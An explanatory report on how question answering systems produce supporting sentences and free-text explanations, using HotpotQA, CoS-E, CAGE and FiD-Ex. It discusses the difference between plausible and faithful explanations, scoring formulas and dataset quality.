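# Supporting sentences and generated explanations in question answering

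## What are supporting sentences, free-text explanations and faithfulness?

A question answering system is a computer program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Many such systems also return an explanation, which is text that should show a reader why the system gave that answer. The system can copy or point to sentences in a document, or it can write an explanation in its own words. Research on the first form developed around questions that a document answers, and research on the second around common-sense questions. The datasets HotpotQA and CoS-E are the usual examples.

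*HOTPOTQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) presents about 113,000 questions that crowd workers (people paid by the task online) wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Answering one of them requires naming the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". Two paragraphs, shortened here, contain the necessary information.

| No. | Paragraph | Content | Marked as supporting |
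|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return to Olympus | "Return to Olympus" is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun. | yes |
| 2 | Return to Olympus | It came out after the band had split up and its singer Andrew Wood, later of Mother Love Bone, had died of an overdose in 1990. | yes |
| 3 | Return to Olympus | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and put the album out on his own label. | no |
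| 4 | Mother Love Bone | Mother Love Bone was an American rock band from Seattle, formed in 1987. | yes |
| 5 | Mother Love Bone | The band existed until 1990. | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | The personality and songs of its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped the group to rise in the Seattle scene. | yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of the band's first album, "Apple". | yes |
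| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album appeared a few months later. | no |

The answer is Malfunkshun, and a reader can retrace it. According to sentence 7, a man called Wood died at the right moment. Sentence 6 gives his full name, sentence 2 places the same Andrew Wood in an earlier band, and sentence 1 names that band. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because answering it requires combining facts from two or more places. Sentence 4 contributes the least of the five, and another person might well have left it out. Yang and colleagues found that crowd workers agreed less about the supporting sentences than about the answers, and suspected that choosing sentences is the more subjective task.

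The other example comes from *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019), which collected explanations for an existing multiple-choice test. The collection is called CoS-E, for Common Sense Explanations. The question is "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" and the choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A crowd worker who was shown that "have fun" was the right choice wrote the explanation "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

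The five marked sentences in the table are supporting sentences, which are copied from the source text or pointed to in it as the explanation of an answer. Yang and colleagues call them supporting facts. The line about hamburgers is a free-text explanation, which is written in new words and may add knowledge that isn't in the input. Many papers call this a free-text rationale or a natural language explanation. Here, "highlight" means words marked in the question or passage as the reason for an answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) use the term more broadly in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of explanations. Their highlights can be any selected part of the input, from single words to whole sentences, so they classify HotpotQA under highlights.

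An explanation for the Malfunkshun question can quote the document that states the facts. The hamburger question has no accompanying document, so the only text available is the question and its answer choices. The CoS-E workers did highlight words in the questions, but a person could mark "hamburger" and "friends" and still leave out the knowledge that connects them to having fun. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, use the same example to argue that extracted words necessarily fall short on such tasks, since at least one step of the reasoning is missing from the input. Free text can supply the missing step, but readers have no source to check it against.

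However, the form of an explanation only loosely matches the task. Another HotpotQA question asks whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. The supporting sentences list three musicians for each band, but the reader has to count them. A free-text explanation could also include the count.

### Support, plausibility and faithfulness

For either kind of explanation, a reader can ask whether the text supports the answer, whether it is convincing, and whether the model relied on it. These questions can have different answers and require different kinds of evidence, though people often treat them as one.

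A text supports a claim if it makes the claim true or likely. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned this into a test that people can apply. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In their example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release of his first solo album, in November 1968. A hearer would agree that, according to this passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out, although it doesn't state his age. The test doesn't depend on whether the passage is true, so a passage with the wrong date of birth would support a wrong age just as strongly. Two people can also settle whether a passage supports a claim without knowing which system produced the claim.

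The other two questions have had fairly stable names since Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to stop mixing them up. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Researchers often measure plausibility by agreement with what people marked or wrote. In question answering, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model's answer depended on.

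Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with a system in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates an explanation for it. The second component learns to produce fitting explanations, but nothing guarantees that its text has anything to do with the decision. They cite Rajani and colleagues among their examples, which is accurate for the variant of that system that generates the explanation after the answer. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

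An invented example shows how this can happen with supporting sentences. Suppose a model answers questions about bands by taking the first band name it finds that does not occur in the question. For the question about "Apple", this crude rule gives the correct answer, Malfunkshun. Suppose also that another part of the model has learned to imitate people's markings and selects sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Sentence 7, on Wood's death, is true and relevant, but the model would still answer Malfunkshun without it, so the sentence is unfaithful as an account of where the answer came from.

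Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe how a language model can cite a document it did not use to reach its answer. A model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a document because the document contains that answer. They call this post-rationalization. A model that had taken the answer from the document would give the same citation, so a reader cannot tell from the output alone which of the two happened.

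Free-text explanations fail in a similar way. Suppose "have fun" was nearly always the right answer when it appeared among the choices in a model's training questions, and the model learned to pick it whenever it appears. Given the hamburger question, the model answers correctly and explains that meals with friends are usually fun. If the question is changed so that one of the friends is choking on the hamburger, and "help him breathe" is added to the choices, the model still answers "have fun" and explains just as fluently that friends enjoy each other's company. Both explanations omit the actual reason for the model's answer, which is that "have fun" was among the choices.

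### What can count as evidence of faithfulness

Reading the explanations more carefully would not have exposed either of these invented models. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that an evaluation of faithfulness must not include human judgement of an explanation's quality. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out using explanations marked by people as an answer key, because these record what a model should have relied on rather than what it did rely on.

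The rule applies to HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues compare the sentences a model chooses with the ones humans marked, and present this as a test of the model's explainability. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the comparison measures plausibility, and Wiegreffe and Marasović interpret overlap with human highlights the same way. For example, the model with the crude rule for band names would get full marks on this test for the "Apple" question.

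Explanations that help people work better are not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what the model had used.

What remains is evidence from the model's behaviour, and it rests on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three of them beneath the tests then in use:

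- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more to the model than others, and the parts contribute independently. Removing the important ones should then change the decision.

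They do not claim that these assumptions are true, and the last one fits multi-hop questions poorly. If a model does follow the chain to Malfunkshun, the contributions of sentences 2 and 7 are not independent, because sentence 7 is of little use without sentence 2, which does not settle the question on its own.

Partly because the assumptions are so hard to satisfy, Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a matter of yes or no. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will differ for some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one, so a yes-or-no test would label every method unfaithful. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for some question answering task, or reliable for one group of similar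 inputs but not for others. The crude band-name model's list of five sentences is partly faithful in this sense. It is right about sentence 1, which the model took the name from, but wrong about most of what mattered.

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed this graded view without a scale, and left developing one as a challenge to the field. Researchers still take up the view, but the scale is still missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), on methods that put a model's internal states into words, adopts the view explicitly. In a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly to check a test against it. Sun adds that, for free-text explanations, it remains unclear whether the current measures capture faithfulness, mere consistency between a model's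 outputs, or something narrower. A faithfulness score is therefore best understood as the result of one particular test.

### Another meaning of "faithful"

Many papers also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement with a source document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a summary unfaithful when it contains something the document does not support. One of their systems correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, but the article never mentioned the year. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for errors in summaries, gives the example that "water is odorless", though true, is unfaithful to a passage claiming that water has a smell. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many researchers confuse this sense with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning.

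In this report, "support" means agreement with a source, and "faithful" describes only the relation between an explanation and the model. Wallat and colleagues instead require a faithful citation both to support the statement and to have had a causal effect on it. We keep the two conditions separate because an explanation can be faithful and useful without support. If a model answers wrongly because it misread a passage, pointing to that passage is a faithful explanation that helps the reader find the mistake, even though the passage doesn't support the answer.

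### Joint models and pipelines

How far an answer and its explanation can diverge depends partly on how the system produces them. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the system designs with three letters: I for the input, R for the rationale (their word for the explanation) and O for the output (the answer).

A joint model, written I→OR, takes the input and produces both the answer and the explanation. The system that Yang and colleagues built for HotpotQA is a joint model with sentences in place of R. A single network finds the answer and estimates the probability that each sentence is a supporting fact. The two tasks share the network's lower layers, but nothing forces the answer to depend on the sentences that the network selects.

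A pipeline uses two separately trained models in sequence. The first, I→R, produces only an explanation, and the second, R→O, answers using only that explanation and any answer choices. Its answer therefore cannot depend on anything in the question that the explanation omits, but how the first model arrived at its explanation is still unclear. For the hamburger question, the second model would have to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question.

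## How does a system learn to pick out supporting sentences?

Most systems learn to pick out supporting sentences by training on examples in which crowd workers have marked the sentences that lead to the answer. Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA partly to provide such examples, because earlier multi-hop datasets contained the right answers but not the facts that support them.

### Collecting questions and markings

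A multi-hop question needs two related paragraphs. In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, and for most sets it was hard to think of a meaningful question. The researchers then used Wikipedia's hyperlinks. When the first paragraph of one article links to a second article, the subject of the second often connects the two. For example, to answer "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", a reader must first identify this person as Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. In the question about "Apple", the connection is Mother Love Bone, which has its own paragraph and also appears in the one about "Return to Olympus".

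Some links between articles are a poor basis for a question. Many articles link to a country they have little in common with, and crowd workers struggle to ask about a subject as technical as IPv4, an internet protocol. The researchers therefore checked categories of popular pages by hand and kept those likely to yield a workable question.

They took about three quarters of the paragraph pairs from these links. For the rest, they drew two entries from one of 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and a worker wrote a question comparing them. Some of these questions have yes-or-no answers so that answering them requires both articles. A reader who has only the article on Iron Maiden can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" but not "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

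Workers then marked the sentences that determine the answer. They already knew the answer and had the two right paragraphs, so their task was easier than a system's.

Yang and colleagues sorted the resulting 112,779 questions by difficulty. The training set received 18,089 questions that mostly needed only one paragraph and 56,814 that their own models answered correctly with high confidence. Of the remaining 37,876 hard questions, 15,661 also went into training. The rest formed a development set, for trying out systems, and two test sets, with 7,405 questions in each of the three. HotpotQA scores therefore measure performance on questions that were hard for the models of 2018. Not all of these questions are truly multi-hop. In a sample of 100, the researchers judged that about 6 needed only one paragraph and 2 had no answer, and later studies found more shortcuts than this sample suggests.

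In Yang and colleagues' "distractor" setting, the system receives ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the right ones. A search program retrieved the other eight, the distractors, from Wikipedia using the question as its query, so they tend to share words with it. In the harder "full wiki" setting, the system has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them.

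### Training on answers and sentences together

Yang and colleagues set a baseline for later systems to beat. They rebuilt a leading question answering network of the time and added a component that identifies supporting sentences. The network reads the question and the paragraphs and turns each word into a list of numbers, called a representation, that reflects the word and its context. One part of the network uses these representations to decide whether the answer is "yes", "no" or a stretch of text, and if it is a stretch of text, which one. The added component uses the representations at the beginning and end of each sentence to calculate the probability, p, that it is a supporting sentence.

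During training, a formula called the cross-entropy loss compares p with the worker's marking, y, which is 1 for a marked sentence and 0 for any other:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

In the "Apple" question, the worker marked sentence 7, about Wood's death. If the network gives that sentence a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 (with natural logarithms), but if it gives a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. The worker did not mark sentence 8, about the album's later appearance, so a probability of 0.9 for that sentence gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the network to reduce this loss and a similar loss for the answer together. Because the two tasks share the lower layers, learning from the sentence markings also changes the representations that the network uses to find the answer.

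This influence could teach the network to attend to the right sentences, as the researchers hoped. But it does not force the network to answer from the selected sentences alone, because the network still has all ten paragraphs when it answers a new question, including the sentences the classifier rejected. Yang and colleagues mention that a pipeline was possible, but say they preferred a single network because it was easier to tune and faster to train.

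*Flexibly Focusing on Supporting Facts, Using Bridge Links*, by Alkhaldi, Chu and Kurohashi, describes later systems that use one model to pick out supporting sentences and another to find the answer. Some of these systems answer from the predicted sentences alone, as a pipeline does. Others don't use the predicted sentences to find the answer, so the answer and its supposed explanation are even less connected than in the 2018 baseline.

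Joint training is still a standard method. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), on training AI agents to do machine learning research, includes an exercise in building a HotpotQA system with a sentence classifier and a weighted sum of the two losses. The exercise requires "the exact set of supporting sentences used", but a classifier trained this way learns to predict which sentences people marked as supporting.

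### Scoring the answer and the sentences

HotpotQA's scores compare a system's output with the worker's answer and markings. Precision is the share of the output that is correct, and recall is the share of the correct material that the system returned. The F1 score combines precision, P, and recall, R, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The formula counts words for answers and sentences for explanations. A stricter score, exact match, is 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise.

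Yang and colleagues added joint scores so that a system could not make up for bad explanations with good answers, or the reverse. They multiply the two precisions and the two recalls, and then calculate F1 from the products:

joint precision = answer precision × sentence precision

joint recall = answer recall × sentence recall

joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

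Suppose a system answers the "Apple" question with "band Malfunkshun" and selects sentences 1, 2, 6 and 8. Only one of the two words in its answer is correct, but the answer contains the whole reference answer, "Malfunkshun". Three of the four sentences it selected are among the five that the worker marked.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
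| Sentences | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Joint | 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 1.00 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0.46 |

The joint F1 is well below the score for either part, and the joint exact match is 0.

Sentence F1 gives every marked sentence the same weight. A system that returned four of the five marked sentences and nothing else would score 0.89, whichever one it left out. Omitting sentence 4 loses some background on Mother Love Bone. Omitting sentence 7 is more serious, because nothing else on the list connects Wood's death with the release of "Apple", and the reader can no longer retrace the answer. The penalty for selecting too many sentences is also small. A system that returned all eight sentences of the two right paragraphs would still score 0.77 on this question.

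### HotpotQA scores since 2018

On the development set in the distractor setting, the 2018 baseline had F1 scores of 58.28 for answers, 66.66 for supporting sentences and 40.86 for both jointly, out of 100. In the full wiki setting, its joint F1 was only 17.73, which Yang and colleagues attribute largely to the difficulty of finding both paragraphs.

They also tested whether the sentence markings improved the answers. The network's answer F1 was 58.28 when it was trained on the markings and 56.19 when it wasn't. They then gave the network less text to read, and its answer F1 rose to 63.58 with only the two right paragraphs and 66.98 with only the marked sentences. More than half of the total rise from 58.28 came from removing the eight distractors, and the rest came from removing unmarked sentences.

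The marked sentences evidently contain enough for the network to answer many of the questions, and the surrounding text makes answering harder. This does not show which sentences the network relied on when it had all ten paragraphs. A working system also could not rely on the markings, since they come from people who knew the answer. Yang and colleagues compared the two-point gain from training on the markings with the much larger gain from supplying the marked sentences directly, and concluded that their way of using the markings was probably not the best.

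Scores have risen a lot since then. The top entry for the distractor setting on the HotpotQA leaderboard dates from August 2023, with an answer F1 of 85.04, a sentence F1 of 90.09 and a joint F1 of 77.54 on the test set. *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A first model scores each of the ten paragraphs together with the question and keeps the two most promising. It then pairs each of these with every other paragraph and scores the pairs, so it can still find the right pair when its first choice is poor. On the development set, it found exactly the right two paragraphs for 97.52 percent of the questions.

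A second model then reads only the selected paragraphs and, like the 2018 baseline, learns to predict the answer and the supporting sentences jointly. It can base its answer on any sentence in those paragraphs, including sentences it does not predict as supporting.

It is hard to say how much systems can still improve, because people do not fully agree on the right sentences either. Yang and colleagues had at least three more workers answer a sample of 1,000 questions and mark the supporting sentences, then scored the original workers against the new ones. The original workers had an answer F1 of 91.40 and a joint F1 of 82.55, but they matched another worker exactly on both answer and sentences for only 52.30 percent of the questions. Zhang and colleagues' system has a joint exact match of 50.53 percent on the test set. The comparison is rough and favours the workers, because the researchers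 scored them against whichever new answer and marking fitted best, while a system has to match a single reference.

General-purpose language models show a different pattern. In *Compiled Memory*, a company preprint, Rhodes and Kang (2026) gave HotpotQA questions to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written instructions but no training on the task. Answer F1 was 78.07 for GPT-4o and 81.69 for Claude, far above the 2018 baseline and not far below the best trained system. Their sentence F1 scores, 60.01 and 63.10, were lower than the baseline's. Neither model is among the newest, and the questions were samples of 500, so small differences mean little. Still, it is odd that models that answer so much better than the baseline are no better at identifying the supporting sentences.

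A likely explanation is that sentence F1 partly rewards knowledge of the workers' habits. The trained systems could learn what workers tend to include from about 90,000 marked questions, while GPT-4o and Claude could not. Rhodes and Kang provide some evidence for this. They had a language model turn GPT-4o's mistakes into extra instructions, one of which was to include the sentence with the compared value and leave out introductory sentences. With the new instructions, Claude's sentence F1 rose by 2.37 points, while its answer F1 barely changed. But the instructions were also longer, and Rhodes and Kang did not test whether the extra length alone had an effect. Workers also don't all follow the same habits. The one who marked the "Apple" question included an introductory sentence, number 4.

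(The joint F1 scores that Rhodes and Kang report are not comparable with the leaderboard's. They multiply the answer F1 by the sentence F1, which would give 0.44 instead of 0.46 in the example above.)

### Pointing to sentences instead of copying them

The trained HotpotQA systems described so far classify every sentence. A text-generating model can instead write its answer followed by the supporting sentences, but it may change them or make up a sentence that is not in the passage. To prevent this, *FiD-Ex* (Lakhotia, Paranjape and colleagues, 2021) puts a marker in front of each sentence of the passage (S1, S2, S3 and so on) and trains the model to output the markers instead of the sentences.

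One example in the FiD-Ex paper is the question "Is Sanskrit the first language of the world?" An earlier system called WT5 would have answered "False" and then generated "Sanskrit belongs to the Indo-European family of languages", followed by a second sentence. FiD-Ex generates "False explanation: S2 explanation: S3", and a program replaces the markers S2 and S3 with the original sentences. The model cannot alter the quoted sentences because it never writes them. It can still produce a marker that matches no sentence, as it did in 2 of 50 imperfect explanations that the researchers examined.

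Lakhotia and colleagues tested the markers on five tasks from ERASER, a collection of datasets with human-marked explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the agreement with the human markings, measured as F1 over words. In both versions, the model could read only a limited stretch of each passage.

| Task | Correct answers, copied text | Correct answers, markers | Agreement, copied text | Agreement, markers |
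|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia passages) | 65.2 | 73.6 | 47.0 | 51.1 |
| MultiRC (answer choices to judge true or false) | 78.1 | 78.5 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| FEVER (claims to check against a passage) | 92.9 | 92.9 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
| Movie Reviews (positive or negative) | 90.5 | 89.0 | 29.3 | 57.5 |
| Evidence Inference (effects of treatments in medical trials) | 66.3 | 63.1 | 14.6 | 29.8 |

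Agreement with people's markings rose on all five tasks and nearly doubled on Movie Reviews. The answers clearly improved only on BoolQ, and they became slightly worse on two tasks. A model can evidently get much better at reproducing people's markings without getting better at the task they are supposed to explain.

When a passage was too long for the model to read at once, the researchers split it into chunks. The model encoded each chunk separately along with the question, then drew on all of them when it wrote the output. On Evidence Inference, where articles run to more than 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), this raised agreement from 29.8 to 50.9 and correct answers from 63.1 to 75.2 percent.

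Lakhotia and colleagues first trained the model on HotpotQA and on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and then on the target task. Agreement rose by 1.4 points on BoolQ and 1.2 on Evidence Inference, with no clear gain on the other tasks. With only a quarter of the BoolQ training data, the gain was 3.2 points. The ability to choose supporting sentences therefore carries over to some extent from one dataset to another, which matters because human markings are expensive.

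FiD-Ex generates its output from left to right and writes its answer before its markers, so the answer "False" is already fixed when the model selects S2 and S3. Selecting those sentences therefore cannot have influenced the answer, though the sentences themselves may well have, since the model had already read them. The markers guarantee that a quotation is genuine, but the model can still attach it to a wrong answer.

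### What agreement with human markings measures

The agreement scores on ERASER, like sentence F1 on HotpotQA, measure plausibility, since they compare a system's selection with one set of human markings. Both are only a rough guide to support, because different sentences can support the same answer. Lakhotia and colleagues examined 50 BoolQ explanations that did not match the human markings perfectly. In 36 percent, the selected sentences overlapped with the marked ones and were adequate on their own, so the markings contained more than a reader needed. Another 8 percent shared no sentence with the markings but were still adequate. In a further 30 percent, the model had selected all the marked sentences and some extra ones. About three quarters of these mismatches therefore gave a reader enough to check the answer.

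Lakhotia and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, arguing that tests of causal influence do not apply to their system because its purpose is to give users evidence for an answer. That position is reasonable if a user wants to verify the answer, but less helpful if they want to know whether the model will get the next question right.

A high sentence score cannot replace the missing test of whether a system's answers depend on the sentences it picks. York University submitted two versions of a system called GAR to the HotpotQA leaderboard. One has an answer F1 of 71.40 and a sentence F1 of 87.27. The other, GAR-NOSF, whose name suggests that it was trained without supporting facts, has an answer F1 of 71.17 and a sentence F1 of 54.76. The second version answers almost as well as the first with a far worse list of sentences, though the two may reach their answers differently. To find out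 whether either version's answers depend on the sentences it lists, someone would have to change the text it reads and see whether its answers change.

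## How does a system learn to write an explanation for a multiple-choice answer?

A system needs explanations written by people to learn to write its own, much as the HotpotQA systems needed sentences that people had marked. Rajani and colleagues built CoS-E, a dataset of such explanations for the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA. They then trained a language model to imitate the explanations and passed its output to a second model, which chose the answer.

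### Collecting the explanations

The first version of CommonsenseQA has about 9,500 questions, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. One question is "After getting drunk people couldn't understand him, it was because of his what?" The choices are "lower standards", "slurred speech" and "falling down". All three relate to being drunk, so a system can't find the answer by picking the choice that fits the topic. People answer about 95 percent of the questions correctly, while the best system before CoS-E answered 54.8 percent correctly.

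A CoS-E worker saw the question, the choices, the right answer and the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The word "predicted" is misleading because the answer came from the test's answer key, not from a model. The workers explained why an answer is right rather than why a system chose it. They highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer, then wrote a short explanation based on those words. For the question about the drunk man, a worker wrote "People who are drunk have difficulty speaking."

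Yang and colleagues measured how much workers agreed for HotpotQA, but nobody can do that here because only one worker explained each question. Quality control was mostly automatic. The web form required workers to highlight something before continuing, and it rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or merely repeated part of the question or an answer choice. Afterwards, the researchers deleted explanations that followed a template, such as "slurred speech is the only option that is correct", and collected new ones.

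Many bad explanations in CoS-E passed the checks. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, cite a question whose answer is "cooties", an imaginary childhood disease, and whose explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". The worker had apparently pasted this from a description of the film *Cooties*, and it passed because it is five words long and does not repeat the question. Another question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer" and the explanation is "health complications", which the four-word minimum should have excluded. Narang and colleagues had five raters judge whether each of 100 CoS-E explanations supported its answer, and a majority said yes for only 16 percent of them.

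Many of the sensible explanations simply state the answer. Rajani and colleagues found that 58 percent of the explanations contain it. A good number also mention wrong choices, because the workers explained the answer by ruling out the alternatives. The researchers saw this as a sign that even people find many of the questions hard to reason about.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Rajani and colleagues call their method CAGE, for Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations. It begins with GPT, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018, which they trained further on the questions and the CoS-E explanations. GPT receives the question, the answer choices and the words "commonsense says", and continues the text from there. The continuation, of at most 20 tokens, is the explanation. Training adjusts GPT's parameters, Θ, to maximise

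Σ log P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋ₖ, …, eᵢ₋₁, C; Θ)

Here C is the input, eᵢ is the i-th token of the worker's explanation, and k is the number of earlier tokens that GPT can take into account. The sum is high if GPT gives a high probability to each token the worker wrote. This is the cross-entropy loss from the HotpotQA systems with the sign reversed, and it also rewards imitating people. The formula does not depend on whether the explanation is true or leads to the right answer.

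A second language model, Google's BERT, then chooses the answer. It scores each choice by reading it together with the question and the explanation as a single text, and the choice with the highest score becomes the answer. CAGE is not a strict pipeline (I→R, then R→O), because BERT still reads the question and can use or ignore the explanation.

Rajani and colleagues also tried the opposite order, which they call rationalization. They added the answer to GPT's input and replaced "commonsense says" with "because", so that GPT would justify that answer. They used the correct answer during training and the system's predicted answer afterwards. In their view, such explanations are not common-sense reasoning, because they depend on the answer.

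The two orders produced similar explanations, which were often identical or differed only in word order or in the choice they named. For a question about where a man put his food for a long hike, GPT wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies" when it explained first, and "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies" when it already had the answer. The researchers also showed people the explanations without the questions and asked them to pick an answer. With either order, they picked the model's answer 42 percent of the time. The wording of an explanation therefore gives a reader little idea of whether the answer came first.

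### Did the explanations improve the answers?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 2019. In the second row, BERT received human explanations during training but only the questions and choices during testing. In the third row, it received GPT's explanations during both.

| | Development set, three choices | Test set, three choices | Test set, five choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without explanations | 63.8 | not given | 56.7 |
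| BERT with human explanations in training only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| CAGE (generated explanations, written before the answer) | 72.6 | 64.7 | 55.7 |

Generated explanations raised accuracy on the development set by 8.8 points. Using human explanations in training raised it by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance with 950 questions.

Rajani and colleagues describe CAGE's 64.7 percent on the three-choice test set as a 10-point improvement over the best earlier result, 54.8 percent. That earlier result came from a GPT model that answered the questions directly, while CAGE added explanations and also used BERT to choose the answers. Without a test result for BERT alone, we can't tell how many of the 10 points came from the explanations.

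Shortly before the paper's final submission, the organisers of CommonsenseQA released version 1.11, which has five choices per question. On this version, generated explanations no longer helped, and CAGE did slightly worse than BERT alone. Using human explanations in training still seemed to help a little.

The explanations had no obvious faults. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens". The right answer was "dresser drawers", but BERT chose something else. A user of this system would have seen one answer with an explanation for another. Rajani and colleagues concluded that adding the explanation to BERT's input was not enough for the harder questions.

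BERT did use explanations to some extent, however. When the researchers replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60 to 30 percent, below the 50 percent that BERT achieved without explanations. The sample is small, but the drop is large enough to show that a bad explanation can lead BERT to choose a wrong answer.

Learning from written explanations can also harm the answers of newer models. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examines 100 cases in which a model trained on explanations answered wrongly but a model trained only on answers did well. The explanation was illogical in 57 percent of these cases, made sense but missed the key point in 18 percent, and only repeated the problem in 23 percent. For example, a model asked to classify the question "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" explained that the question was about the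 position Willie Davis played in baseball. Because the researchers selected only failures, the percentages do not show how often training on explanations does harm.

### Highlights and free text on the same questions

CoS-E has both highlights and a free-text explanation for each question, so Rajani and colleagues could compare the two. This time BERT received the human explanations both in training and on the development set.

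| What BERT read besides the answer choices | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Question | 63.8 |
| Highlights, without the rest of the question | 53.0 |
| Question and highlights | 70.0 |
| Free text, without the question | 84.5 |
| Question and free text | 89.8 |

Highlights improved accuracy by 6.2 points, although they only repeated words already in the question. Free text improved it by 26 points, and BERT did almost as well when it had the free text without the question.

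This comparison is unfair to highlights because the workers knew the right answer. A worker writing freely can name it, as 58 percent of the explanations do, but a worker marking words in the question usually can't because the answer isn't there. BERT could therefore answer many questions by picking the choice mentioned in the explanation. Researchers call this label leakage, and it makes many other measurements of free-text explanations hard to interpret. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unfair and treat the results as an upper limit on what generated explanations could achieve.

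Another test used only the explanations that shared no word with any answer choice, about 23 percent of the total. Accuracy was 67.6 percent, higher than with the question alone but lower than with highlights. BERT had far fewer explanations to learn from, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, it suggests that much of the 26-point gain came from explanations that mention the choices.

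When people saw CoS-E explanations without the questions, they picked the right answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for BERT. BERT had learned from thousands of these explanations and may have picked up habits of the workers who wrote them that a newcomer would not notice. Some people may also have guessed carelessly.

BERT's higher accuracy with free text is still consistent with Wiegreffe and colleagues' argument that highlights miss a step of the reasoning. The question about the drunk man does not say that drunk people have difficulty speaking, but the worker's sentence does, without using either word of "slurred speech". The accuracy figures do not show how much of the improvement comes from such knowledge and how much comes from giving away the answer.

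These results also don't show that free text is better than supporting sentences. The highlights in CoS-E are words from the question, so they give BERT no new information. A supporting sentence comes from a document and often adds a fact that isn't in the question, such as the date of Andrew Wood's death. A fair comparison would need questions that come with a document, and explanations of both kinds from people who had not seen the answers.

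### e-SNLI, ECQA and WT5

Before CoS-E, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, collected free-text explanations for about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a system has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." A worker's explanation was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

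The workers who wrote the e-SNLI explanations highlighted words first, as workers later did for CoS-E, but under stricter rules. They had to use at least half of the highlighted words in their explanation and add other words that connected them. For a contradiction, they had to highlight something in both sentences. The researchers replaced the 11 percent of explanations that followed a template. They measured an error rate of 9.62 percent in a sample of 1,000 explanations. Narang and colleagues' raters accepted 78 percent of the e-SNLI explanations they saw, nearly five times the rate for CoS-E.

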